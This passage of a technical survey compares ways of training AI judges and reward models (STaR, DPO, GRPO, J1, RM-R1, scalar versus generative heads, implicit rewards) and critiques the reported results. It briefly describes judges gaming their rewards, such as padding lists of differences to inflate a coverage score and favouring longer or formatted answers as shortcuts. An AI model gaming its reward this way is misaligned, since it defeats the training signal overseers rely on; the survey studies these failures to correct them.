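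Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of who wrote the rationales. Three models wrote rationales without knowing the correct verdict, and the usual filter removed those that reached the wrong one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama judge trained on the rest in the first round, then on rationales it wrote itself. The paper lists three unnumbered results for each source, which its description implies are successive rounds. Each cell gives accuracy on UltraFeedback, then on RewardBench.

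| Writer of the first round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B (the judge itself) | 68.6 / 77.3 | 67.7 / 77.6 | 67.4 / 77.1 |
| Llama 70B | 70.5 / 77.1 | 70.1 / 68.8 | 69.6 / 63.4 |
| GPT-4 | 62.9 / 69.6 | 68.6 / 75.6 | 71.7 / 78.3 |

The GPT-4 row fits the off-policy explanation well. Training on GPT-4's rationales left the judge worse than an untrained one on both tests, and rounds of training on the judge's own text reversed the loss. A judge trained entirely on GPT-4's rationales stayed at 62.6% and 70.5%.

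The Llama 70B row doesn't fit this pattern. Rationales from the larger Llama did no harm in the first round. The judge lost nearly 14 points on RewardBench afterwards, when it was training on its own rationales, which Mahan and colleagues describe as "somewhat worse generalization". If the rows are in the order they appear to be, unfamiliar text can hurt a judge, but something else can hurt it just as much. The table gives only one number per cell, so variation between runs may also explain part of the pattern.

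### Reinforcement learning with the label as the answer key

In 2025 several groups began training judges mostly by reinforcement learning instead of on written examples. The judge is the policy, and it writes its reasoning in any form before giving a verdict. A program extracts the verdict, and the reward depends on whether it matches the preference label. Researchers had already trained models such as DeepSeek-R1 to solve mathematics problems this way.

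The usual algorithm is GRPO, with several judgments of one case as the group. Each gets a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. If a fraction $p$ of the group is right, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives these standardized rewards, known as advantages:

$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

If six of the eight verdicts are right, each right judgment gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If only two are right, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58. The update makes every token of a judgment more likely if the judgment's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all eight verdicts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the case.

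GRPO gives the most weight to a rare success on a hard case, whereas hard cases have little effect under STaR. Like STaR-DPO, GRPO also learns from wrong judgments. It always trains on text from the current version of the judge, so the text never drifts far off-policy.

Whitehouse and colleagues train their J1 judges with this method, using no human preference labels. Their 22,000 training pairs are synthetic. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the rejected answer is a solution with the wrong final result. For 17,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user requests, a model writes a distorted version of the request and answers it. That answer may be good, but it is labelled as the rejected one because it responds to the wrong request. Every pair appears in both orders within the same training batch.

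J1 can be compared unusually directly with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge that several of the same researchers trained on the same pairs with two rounds of DPO. On PPE, a benchmark of about 23,000 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 55.5% without judge training, 54.1% as EvalPlanner and 59.8% as J1. At 70 billion parameters, the corresponding scores were 65.8%, 67.9% and 69.6%. The prompt probably doesn't explain J1's lead, because J1 did about equally well with a prompt like EvalPlanner's, which asks the judge to plan its evaluation before carrying it out.

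The smaller J1 judge improved on the untrained model by 16 points on RewardBench (from 69.5% to 85.7%), compared with about 4 on PPE. PPE is the better guide to what the training achieved, because the team used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each model to keep. At 70 billion parameters, EvalPlanner scored slightly higher than J1 on RewardBench (93.8% against 93.3%).

J1 also tested a negative reward, instead of zero, for wrong verdicts. Scores fell by 6.3 points on FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs about following several instructions at once, and by 2.6 on RM-Bench, which tests for subtle errors and stylistic bias, but rose by 2.9 on JudgeBench. However, standardizing rewards by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation removes any fixed shift or rescaling, so rewards of 1 and −1 give exactly the same advantages as 1 and 0. If J1 standardized rewards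 this way, these differences are probably variation between runs, and differences of similar size between other J1 variants may be too.

Standardization can also cancel a reward that developers meant to have an effect. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) added a bonus meant to encourage right judgments in both orders, but it doubled the reward of either every right judgment in a group or none of them. The doubling cancels out when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the bonus had essentially no effect, as they acknowledge. J1's optional reward for being right in both orders did work, cutting flipped verdicts on one part of PPE from 36.8% to 28.7%.

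*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), from a University of Illinois group, adds a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. The group gave stronger models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preference pairs with their labels and asked for reasoning that justified each label. They fine-tuned the judge on about 8,700 of these examples, then trained it using GRPO, with a reward of 1 or −1, on a cleaned collection of general preference pairs plus pairs from mathematics and code.

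The prompt has the judge classify each case as chat or as a problem with a right answer. For chat, the judge writes a weighted list of criteria, justifies them and applies them. For a problem, it first writes its own solution and then compares both responses with it. That solution serves the same purpose as the reference solution that the mathematics recipe supplied from outside. The J1 judges also came to write reference answers, under a simpler prompt.

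Averaged over RewardBench, RM-Bench and a third benchmark, RM-R1 scored 73.9% at 7 billion parameters, 77.8% at 14 billion and 81.2% at 32 billion. The best earlier model in the comparison, a scalar model with 70 billion parameters, averaged 78.8%, though it still beat RM-R1 on RewardBench. A second set of RM-R1 models, which already had general reasoning training from DeepSeek-R1, skipped the supervised stage. These did worse at 7 billion parameters (69.2%) but slightly better at the two larger sizes (79.6% and 81.5%), so larger models may not need examples specifically of judging.

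RM-R1 first trains the judge on justifications written by a model that was told the correct answer, the same method that led to poor generalization for Mahan and colleagues. Chen and colleagues warn that judges trained this way often overfit to patterns in the examples, so they add reinforcement learning to correct this. They also found that reinforcement learning alone did not bring out the model's full reasoning ability. Justifications written with the answer known seem to be tolerable as a starting point, provided that the judge then trains at length on its own text.

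Raychev and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of training methods. They trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judges to choose the better of two short stories, and measured agreement with a reference judge on held-out pairs. Agreement was 60.0% without training, 60.7% with STaR, 64.7% with training to imitate the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and 83.2% with GRPO.

The gap is very large, though it may be specific to this task. The labels come from a 32-billion-parameter answer-only judge that the team trained on Reddit votes, and that judge agrees with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Some of what the small model learned through GRPO could be the reference judge's particular preferences, which it can't work out by reasoning but can learn from thousands of rewards. The test pairs also resemble the training pairs, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the judges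 handle unfamiliar material. The experiment left out STaR-DPO, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from learning from wrong judgments and how much from continually generating new judgments. The poor result for STaR looks reliable, as it matches what Mahan and colleagues found on different data (two of the researchers, Lile and Rafailov, worked on both papers).

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

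All of these recipes check only the verdict, not the reasoning. GRPO, for example, gives every token of a judgment the same advantage, so if a judge writes a bad critique but happens to pick the right answer, training makes the whole critique more likely.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. Answer A lists economic crisis, social inequality, Enlightenment ideas and war debt. Answer B mostly blames Louis XVI's weak leadership. The judge wrote that both answers were factually correct and picked A for its better structure. The human annotator also preferred A, but because B was inaccurate.

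To find out how often this happens, the team used HelpSteer3, a preference dataset in which annotators also explained their choices. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each judge's critique with the human one, and the critique counted as flawed if the two had too little in common. By this measure, the critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge. The true rates are probably lower, because a judge can have a good reason that the annotator didn't mention. On competition mathematics, by contrast, models almost never reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

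GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro both checked critiques more accurately when they had a human explanation for comparison. On 49 hand-labeled critiques, GPT-5-mini was right 49% of the time when it checked the critique directly and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main arguments with those of the human explanation. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 73% and 92%. The sample is tiny, but the gap is large for both models, which suggests that checking the reasons behind a judgment is no easier than judging.

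The reward that Wang and colleagues settled on is 0 for a wrong verdict and

$$R = 1 + \lambda s$$

for a right one, where $s$ is 1 if the critique overlaps enough with the human explanation and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. Now a group of eight right verdicts can still teach the judge something, because their rewards can differ.

Most preference data has no human explanations, so the team trained an auxiliary model to predict the reward from the pair and the critique. It outputs a single number, so a scalar reward model is scoring the generative model's critiques. The team had to keep retraining it as the judge's critiques changed, because a frozen version steadily lost accuracy. Giving the bonus only on pairs with human explanations worked worse than giving no bonus, apparently because the training signals from the two kinds of data then conflicted.

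At 7 billion parameters, the bonus improved accuracy on all seven benchmarks tested, by between 0.4 and 3.2 points and by 1.9 points on average. (The paper implies an average gain of 3.2 points, but the average it states for the full method, 64.8%, doesn't match the seven scores it lists, which average 63.4%.) Each training step took 26% longer.

The critiques improved more clearly. In one test, another model rewrote answers guided only by a judge's critiques. On a set of programming problems, 87.2% of the rewritten answers were correct with critiques from the new judge, compared with 82.3% with critiques from a judge trained on verdicts alone. On mathematics, the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%. The same judge selected the answers in both cases, so the difference comes from the content of the critiques.

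Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tackle the same problem in *RIGHTDIFF* by controlling the form of the rationale. Their judge, RightDiff, lists the differences between two answers and marks each as material or immaterial. It then turns the material differences into criteria and applies them to reach a verdict. A large Qwen model wrote the training examples without seeing the label. It wrote the criteria from only the prompt and the list of differences, not the answers themselves, which made it harder to invent criteria that favored one answer.

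In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward is the product of two numbers. The first is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is not. The second measures how much of a stored list of reference evidence the judge's differences and criteria cover. A judge could inflate the second number by listing everything it can, or by making one vague remark that matches several items. To prevent this, the number of claims that count is limited to the number of items on the list, and each claim can match only one item. Without the limit on claims, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

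Ordinary verdict-only training can make a judge's reasons worse while barely improving its accuracy. Before this training, the 8-billion-parameter judge had 74.5% accuracy on HelpSteer3 pairs and a spurious correctness rate of 10.8%, meaning right verdicts that the reference evidence did not support. Reinforcement learning on the verdict alone raised accuracy only to 75.1% but more than doubled spurious correctness, to 22.5%. On RM-Bench, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 71.8%.

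With the combined reward, spurious correctness dropped to 4.6%. A low rate is partly to be expected, because another Qwen model, not the annotators, wrote the reference evidence for the test, and RightDiff had trained to match this kind of evidence. The accuracy scores don't depend on the reference evidence, and they were 2.6 points higher on HelpSteer3 and 4.3 points higher on RM-Bench than with verdict-only training.

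## Scalar heads and written judgments trained on the same data

To test whether writing a judgment helps, researchers can train a scalar version and a generative version of one base model on the same examples and compare them. Mahan and colleagues did this with preference pairs, and Zhang and colleagues with solutions to mathematics problems. In both studies, the judge that wrote out its reasoning did better than the scalar version on unfamiliar data. On familiar data, it did better in one study and tied or did worse in the other. A 2025 comparison found a similar advantage on unfamiliar data for judges that write no reasoning, which makes the first two results harder to interpret.

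### Preference pairs

Mahan and colleagues trained every model in their comparison from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These included a Bradley-Terry scalar model, an answer-only judge and STaR-DPO, which writes a rationale. They also retrained PairRM, an existing design that reads both answers together but still outputs a number.

The comparison was run twice, once with training on UltraFeedback's general requests and once with training on UltraInteract's reasoning problems. The UltraFeedback labels come from GPT-4, so a high score on that dataset means agreement with another language model.

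The table shows accuracy in percent. The paper's text gives exact figures for only some models, and the others appear in bar charts, so several cells show the range or limit that the text implies.

| Judge | UltraFeedback training: UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback training: RewardBench | UltraInteract training: UltraInteract | UltraInteract training: RewardBench reasoning | UltraInteract training: rest of RewardBench |
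|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with rationale | 67.8 | 75.2 or 77.8 | 68.8 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| Scalar (Bradley-Terry) | 73–74 | below 78.9 | about 94 | below 50 | below 78.0 |
| PairRM | 73–74 | below 78.9 | about 94 | below 70.8 | below 78.0 |
| Answer-only | 73–74 | 78.9 | about 94 | 70.8 | below 78.0 |
| STaR-DPO | 73.9 | 81.9 | 90.2 | 87.2 | 75.0 |

Once a model was trained, the format made no visible difference on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. But the untrained Llama scored 67.75% when it wrote a rationale and 52.25%, barely better than guessing, when it gave only a letter.

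On RewardBench, STaR-DPO came first, 3 points ahead of the answer-only judge, and both beat the scalar model and PairRM. Most of the 3 points come from the safety section, where STaR-DPO scored 91.0% and none of the trained models without rationales scored above 81.8%. Safety examples make up about a quarter of the benchmark, so a gap of at least 9.2 points there adds at least 2.3 points to the overall gap. The two generative judges scored close to each other on chat and reasoning.

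Training on UltraInteract produced a much sharper contrast. The three models without rationales scored about 94% on held-out pairs, around 4 points more than STaR-DPO. On RewardBench's reasoning section, the scalar model fell below 50%, so it preferred the wrong answer more often than the right one. The answer-only judge scored 70.8%, the untrained judge 76.6% and STaR-DPO 87.2%. For judging new kinds of reasoning problems, training on UltraInteract without rationales was therefore worse than no training. On the rest of RewardBench, which has little to do with UltraInteract's problems, the untrained judge beat all the trained ones.

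The generative judges used more compute in these comparisons. Their scores come from majority votes over 32 sampled judgments, while a scalar model scores each answer once. Mahan and colleagues report that voting adds 3.8% on RewardBench after UltraFeedback training. Whether that figure is in percentage points or relative, a single STaR-DPO judgment would score between 78% and 79%, about the same as the answer-only judge. So for general requests, there is little evidence here that a single written judgment is more accurate than an answer without reasoning. After UltraInteract training, voting would explain only part of the 16-point lead over the answer-only judge, since its reported gain is 4.9%.

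The paper's abstract makes some of the differences look bigger than they are by giving them as relative percentages. It reports that trained generative judges beat untrained ones by 9% to 31% in distribution. The scores behind those figures are 73.9 against 67.75 and 90.2 against 68.8, so the gains are about 6 and 21 points.

The abstract also claims a lead of 10% to 45% over scalar models out of distribution, but it's less clear what these percentages mean. If the 45% refers to the reasoning section and is relative, the scalar model scored about 60% there, which contradicts the statement that it did worse than chance. If it is in percentage points, the model scored about 42%. The 10% probably refers to UltraFeedback training, and on either reading it would put that scalar model at 72% to 74% on RewardBench. So the same kind of scalar model, built on the same backbone, transferred tolerably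 from one dataset and badly from the other.

### Correct and incorrect solutions

In a test closer to practical use, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write many solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Each verifier then picked one solution per problem, and its score is the percentage of picks that were correct. Every verifier chose from the same solutions, so differences in score come only from how they chose.

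The baseline is a correctness classifier, not a Bradley-Terry model. The answer-only verifier computes its score in nearly the same way as the classifier and performed comparably or slightly better. Adding a rationale made a larger difference.

Gemini solved 73% of GSM8K problems with no verifier and 93.4% when the reasoning verifier chose among many generated solutions. The 20-point gain measures the value of generating many solutions and picking well. The classifier captures part of the same gain, so the reasoning verifier's lead over it is smaller than 20 points. The paper reports that this lead is consistent on GSM8K but shows its size only in charts.

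The researchers then took verifiers trained only on GSM8K and tested them on 500 harder problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition mathematics. Using the 9-billion-parameter reasoning verifier to pick from 32 solutions raised the share of problems solved from 28% to 44.6%. This verifier beat the classifier at every difficulty level and did especially well in algebra and pre-calculus. It also matched the classifier's 32-solution result with 6.4 times fewer solutions.

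The table gives the paper's scores for both verifiers on the mathematics subjects in MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Each score is the percentage of questions answered correctly, and the verifiers had again trained only on grade-school problems.

| MMLU subject | No verifier | Classifier | Reasoning verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
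| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

The reasoning verifier's lead grows from 0.5 points to 3.5 as the subjects move further from the training data, which is consistent with the idea that rationales help most on unfamiliar problems. The classifier still provides most of the gain from using a verifier, with 22.6 of the 23.9 points in high-school mathematics and 5.4 of the 8.5 in college mathematics. MMLU has only 100 test questions in each of the last two subjects, so leads of 3.1 and 3.5 points amount to about three questions each. The reasoning verifier leads in all four subjects, which is stronger evidence than its lead in any one of them.

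These scores average 32 rationales, but in college mathematics the reasoning verifier could beat the classifier with just one, so its advantage there doesn't depend entirely on voting.

The biggest gains came on two artificial tasks, joining the last letters of a list of words and sorting the words alphabetically. Verifiers built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model were trained on lists of two to four words and then judged solutions for lists of five or six. The reasoning verifier raised the average share of problems solved from 5% to 45.3%, almost as high as a perfect verifier could have achieved with the same solutions. Few real judging tasks favor a written check as much as these two. A program wrote the training rationales, so they contained no mistakes, and a longer list only requires more of the same steps.

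The verifiers also differed in their training. Only the generative verifiers were also trained to write correct solutions, which improved their verification on every task. The reasoning verifier also had Gemini's rationales, and in a separate experiment it became more accurate when the team supplied several for each solution. All the verifiers had the same solutions and labels, but the reasoning verifier had far more text explaining what was wrong with the incorrect solutions. Some of its lead may therefore come from this extra training rather than from reasoning at inference.

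### Judges that write no reasoning

In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) compared scalar models with answer-only judges, so neither wrote a rationale. They trained both on 400,000 examples from Unified-Feedback, which combines several preference datasets, and held out 1,000 pairs to test them on familiar data. For unfamiliar data, they used RewardBench and HHH-Alignment, a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They repeated the experiment with two Llama backbones.

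| Backbone and format | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, scalar | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answer-only | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, scalar | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, answer-only | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |

The scalar models did better on familiar pairs, while the answer-only judges did better on RewardBench. The RewardBench result is much more secure. With 1,000 familiar test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the scalar models' leads of 2.5 and 3.0 points could be partly luck. Both backbones were tested on the same pairs, so the two leads are not independent evidence. RewardBench has about three times as many examples, and the answer-only judges led by about 6 points at both sizes. They also led in all four sections, by as much as 10 points on reasoning at the smaller size (71.1%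 against 61.1%). On HHH-Alignment, the smaller answer-only judge led by only 1.1 points and did worse than the scalar model on harmlessness.

Extra inference compute can't account for much of this, because neither model samples 32 rationales. The scalar model reads each answer once, and the answer-only judge reads the pair once in each order and averages the two results.

The loss function can't explain it either. When A is the preferred answer, the answer-only judge's training loss is $-\log \sigma(z_A - z_B)$, which is the Bradley-Terry loss with the logits of the two letters in place of scores. The remaining differences are that the answer-only judge reads both answers together and uses the language model's original output layer instead of a new head.

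The other studies don't suggest that either of those two features explains the result on its own. PairRM also reads both answers together, but Mahan and colleagues found that it did worse on RewardBench than their answer-only judge. Zhang and colleagues' answer-only verifier also outputs an ordinary word, but it reads one solution at a time, and it gained little or nothing over the classifier. The advantage may require both features, or it may depend on the kind of data, since one study used mathematics and the others used general preferences.

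Wang and colleagues also tried to improve the scalar models by adding a language-modeling loss during training. At 8 billion parameters, this raised accuracy to 72.7% on familiar pairs and 77.4% on RewardBench, where it removed more than half of the answer-only judge's lead. At 3 billion, it lowered accuracy on both tests. A simple change to the training recipe can therefore change a scalar model's accuracy by about as much as the difference between formats, but the change is not always an improvement.

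Their full method, which gives the paper its name, is an answer-only judge with an additional first stage. The model learns to write both answers to a prompt, with no information about which is better, before it learns to choose between them. During the second stage the team also uses label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability on the rejected answer. The loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma(z_A-z_B) + \epsilon\,(z_A-z_B),$$

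and the second term penalizes very large gaps between the logits. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 70.4% on familiar pairs and 85.1% on RewardBench, better than the plain scalar model on both. Label smoothing without the first stage reached only 80.7% on RewardBench. The scalar models never received that first stage, so the result shows that the new training method is good but says less about the two formats.

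The team also used the models for best-of-N selection, with up to 244 answers per prompt. They scored the selected answers with two other reward models, one trained on Unified-Feedback and one on preferences that better matched the test prompts. Answers picked by scalar models scored well with the first and less well with the second, in line with the accuracy results. For the plain models of both formats, the second score began to fall with more than roughly 50 answers to choose from. It held up better for answers picked by the full GRAM method. No humans rated the answers, so this test depends on the second reward model being accurate.

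### What a shared backbone leaves uncontrolled

Training scalar and generative reward models from the same backbone may favor one format. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a human preference dataset, trained scalar models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Training a generative reward model from the same starting point with reinforcement learning didn't work. The paper concluded that the method needs a model that already reasons before it responds, and switched to Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a related reasoning model. The final scalar and generative models therefore have different backbones. Using the same one for both would have made the comparison cleaner, but it would have tested the generative method on a model it didn't suit.

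The learning rate raises a similar problem. Mahan and colleagues used $10^{-6}$ for the scalar model, PairRM, the answer-only judge and STaR-DPO, but a newly added head might need a different rate from an output layer that was trained with the original language model. They don't report searching for the best rate for each format. This matters most for the scalar model's result below 50%, which is so poor that a second training run or another learning rate would be worth trying before treating it as typical.

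The evidence is also narrow. The largest backbone in the three main studies has 9 billion parameters, and all of them date from 2024. Both preference studies rely heavily on RewardBench to test on unfamiliar data, so any peculiarity of that benchmark affects both sets of results. Together, the three studies use three preference datasets, one set of grade-school problems and two word-list tasks.

### Comparisons from 2026

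In August 2026, Wang, Zhu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on GRAM, again trained scalar and generative models on the same preference data, this time with a generative model that reasons before its verdict. They report in *RRC* that the generative model was clearly more accurate on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, although most of the advantage disappeared when they used the two models to train a policy. The earlier comparisons used neither benchmark, so this is useful evidence that the pattern isn't confined to RewardBench. However, the backbone was the same 3-billion-parameter Llama from 2024, and the dataset included explanations written by human annotators, which only the generative model could learn from.

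Raychev and colleagues used newer backbones, five Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge on held-out story pairs more often than answer-only judges did. Mahan and colleagues had found no advantage for rationales on this kind of familiar test. The new advantage may be due to better training, because the reasoning judges learned through GRPO and the answer-only judges through ordinary supervised training. Raychev and colleagues caution that their experiment compares two complete training methods and doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. It also has no scalar model and no unfamiliar test, so it can't confirm or refute the main result of 2024.

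*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), which combines a scalar reward model with a generative one on 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 backbones, lists scores for several independently trained scalar models. Skywork-Reward-V2, built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, averages 83.2% over RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, while an older Skywork scalar model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, averages 76.0%. Both models are scalar, so the 7-point gain came without a change of format, and it is about as large as the answer-only judge's lead in *GRAM*.

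Nearly all of the gain comes from the two harder benchmarks. On RewardBench, the newer Skywork model scores 93.7% and the older one 93.1%. The older model also outscores GRAM's scalar model by 19 points there, even though both have a scalar head on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Those two models differ in training data and recipe, which affected RewardBench scores about three times as much as the choice between a scalar head and an answer-only judge.

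## Why scalar heads lose accuracy on new data, and when they do not

A common explanation for scalar models' trouble with unfamiliar data is that a scalar head usually starts from random weights, so it has to learn what "better" means from the preference pairs alone. A generative judge keeps the language model's output layer from pretraining, where the text is full of reviews, corrections and arguments about which answer is right.

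The explanation is weaker than it sounds. The head is a tiny part of the model, and its input is a hidden state from the same pretrained network that a generative judge uses. The original output layer also provides little judging ability by itself. In Mahan and colleagues' tests, a Llama model with no training as a judge scored barely above chance on UltraFeedback unless it wrote a rationale first. Pretraining seems to help judging mainly when the model writes out its reasoning.

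### Rewards that use the output layer without judging

A developer can also get a reward from the output layer without asking for any judgment. An implicit reward model scores an answer by how much more likely training has made the model to write it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

This reward is the quantity inside the DPO loss, applied to ordinary answers. "Dolphin and shark" gets a high reward if the trained model $\pi$ is more likely to write it than its frozen copy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is. The reward is computed from these probabilities without prompting the model to assess the answer, whereas a generative judge gets the answer in its prompt and outputs a verdict on it.

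Several studies had found that implicit reward models generalize worse than scalar heads. To find out why, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025, *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*) trained both on the same pairs, from the same models and with the same Bradley-Terry loss. In a small experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen answers agreed ("A truthful reply is yes") and the rejected ones disagreed ("My judgement: no"). Both kinds of model learned this perfectly. The researchers then reworded the answers, for example to "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The scalar heads still got every pair right, while the implicit reward models got about 2% right.

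The mathematics shows where the difference comes from. Suppose training changes only the final layer and leaves the hidden states alone. One gradient step on a preference pair adds a multiple of $h_+ - h_-$ to the scalar head's weights, where $h_+$ and $h_-$ are the hidden states of the chosen and rejected answers. The score of any other answer, with hidden state $h$, then changes by

$$\Delta r = \eta\, g\, \langle h,\; h_+ - h_- \rangle, \qquad g = \sigma(r_- - r_+),$$

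where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the two answers' current scores. The score goes up if $h$ is more like the chosen answer's hidden state than the rejected one's. Since answers with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states, training on "yes" also raises the score of "certainly".

In an implicit reward model, the update also depends on the exact tokens. Words that could fill the same place in a sentence share a fixed total probability, so making "yes" more likely can make "certainly" less likely. Training can therefore lower the reward of an answer that means the same as the chosen one, and this can reduce accuracy to 2% when guessing would give 50%.

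Razin and colleagues also rule out the explanation that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers before it can reward them. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognize routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Its implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a scalar head, but the model couldn't write a single valid route.

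An answer-only judge doesn't have the problem with rewording, because its verdict is "Yes" or "No" however the answer is phrased. An appendix to the same paper shows that its updates, like a scalar head's, depend mainly on hidden states, and it also judged the reworded answers perfectly. The appendix then compares it with the other two on real data, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on either 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs or 1,000 pairs of mathematics solutions from the RewardMATH dataset. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

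| Training data | Test data | Scalar head | "Yes" judge | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5 | 66.6 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 61.6 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 91.8 | 51.5 |
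| RewardMATH | General requests and code | 50.5 | 56.3 | 51.7 |

The scalar heads trained on UltraFeedback beat the "Yes" judges on familiar pairs and matched them on unfamiliar ones, even though having only 2,000 training pairs should most disadvantage a head learning from scratch. After RewardMATH training, the "Yes" judges did 7 points worse on RewardBench's mathematics and about 6 points better on general requests and code, where their 56.3% accuracy was still not much better than guessing. Each test set has only 200 pairs, so differences of 3 or 4 points could be luck.

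Keeping the original output layer is not enough to make a judge generalize. The answer-only judges in *GRAM* beat scalar models on RewardBench, but they read both answers together, while the "Yes" judge reads one at a time.

Answer formatting may partly explain the implicit reward models' 72.0% on mathematics and code, an apparent exception. About three quarters of their lead over the scalar heads comes from RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where they scored 73.7% and the scalar heads 51.3%. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the correct solutions in that set put the final answer in a LaTeX box, while the incorrect ones put it after the heading "# Answer", a difference that a reward sensitive to exact tokens could pick up. On RewardMATH's pairs, the two kinds of model were level.

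### What a rationale adds

Writing a rationale lets the judge work through a case, for example by redoing a calculation or checking an answer against each of the user's instructions. If that is why generative judges do better on unfamiliar data, their advantage should be largest on cases that need this kind of work.

The *HelpSteer3-Preference* experiments fit this prediction. The dataset has about 40,000 response pairs, each compared by at least three people, and covers general requests, science, code and 13 languages other than English. The team trained scalar and generative models on the same parts of it, and on HelpSteer2, an earlier, smaller dataset. They tested both kinds of model on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer to a chat prompt can differ from the right one by a single word. Each cell shows the scalar model's accuracy, then the generative model's with one written judgment per case.

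| Training data | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, English | 75.4 / 73.6 | 84.5 / 92.7 | 69.3 / 74.7 | 90.4 / 90.4 |
| HelpSteer3, other languages | 86.2 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 91.9 | 66.8 / 74.7 | 94.1 / 92.9 |
| HelpSteer3, all | 73.6 / 73.7 | 82.7 / 91.4 | 66.1 / 75.0 | 91.4 / 90.6 |
| HelpSteer2 | 77.6 / 69.9 | 74.1 / 91.2 | 63.7 / 73.9 | 93.8 / 92.0 |

The generative judges lead by 8 to 17 points in mathematics and by 5 to 10 in code. In chat and safety they are level or behind, trailing by up to 9 points in chat.

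The mathematics column also supports a version of the pretraining explanation. The generative judge scored between 91% and 93% whichever preference data it trained on, while the scalar model ranged from 74% to 85%. The generative judge's skill at checking mathematics must therefore have come almost entirely from its base model. A judge that writes can apply what its base model already does well, but a scalar head has to learn from preference pairs which solutions are sound.

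The generative judges, however, had to start from a reasoning model and the scalar models did not, so some of the generative judges' lead in mathematics and code may come from the reasoning model's earlier training. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that a generative judge's accuracy is closely related to its base model's own reasoning performance, especially in mathematics and code. A judge's accuracy on new data would then depend on what its base model can solve.

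Voting had a separate and smaller effect on RM-Bench. Averaging 32 judgments added 1.3 points for each of the three generative judges trained on HelpSteer3. On JudgeBench, which has harder questions, it added 3.5 to 4 points, which sometimes determined whether the generative judge beat the scalar model. The judge trained on English data scored 73.4% there with one judgment and 77.1% with 32, while the scalar model trained on the same data scored 73.7%.

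### Length, formatting and other shortcuts

When the more accurate answer in a training pair is also the longer one, a reward model can fit the label by learning to favor either accuracy or length. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on natural language feedback, count this ambiguity among the basic weaknesses of Bradley-Terry training. The model has to learn which feature mattered from patterns across many pairs, and a pattern such as "longer is better" may hold in the training data but fail on other data.

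RM-Bench tests for this by writing each answer in three styles: short, longer, and longer with headings, bold text and lists. A pair is easy if the correct answer has the more elaborate style and hard if the wrong one does. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports that an older Skywork scalar model, built on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma, got 88.9% of easy pairs right and 42.1% of hard ones. Random guessing would get half the hard pairs right, so a score below that means the model relied on a cue that pointed to the wrong answer.

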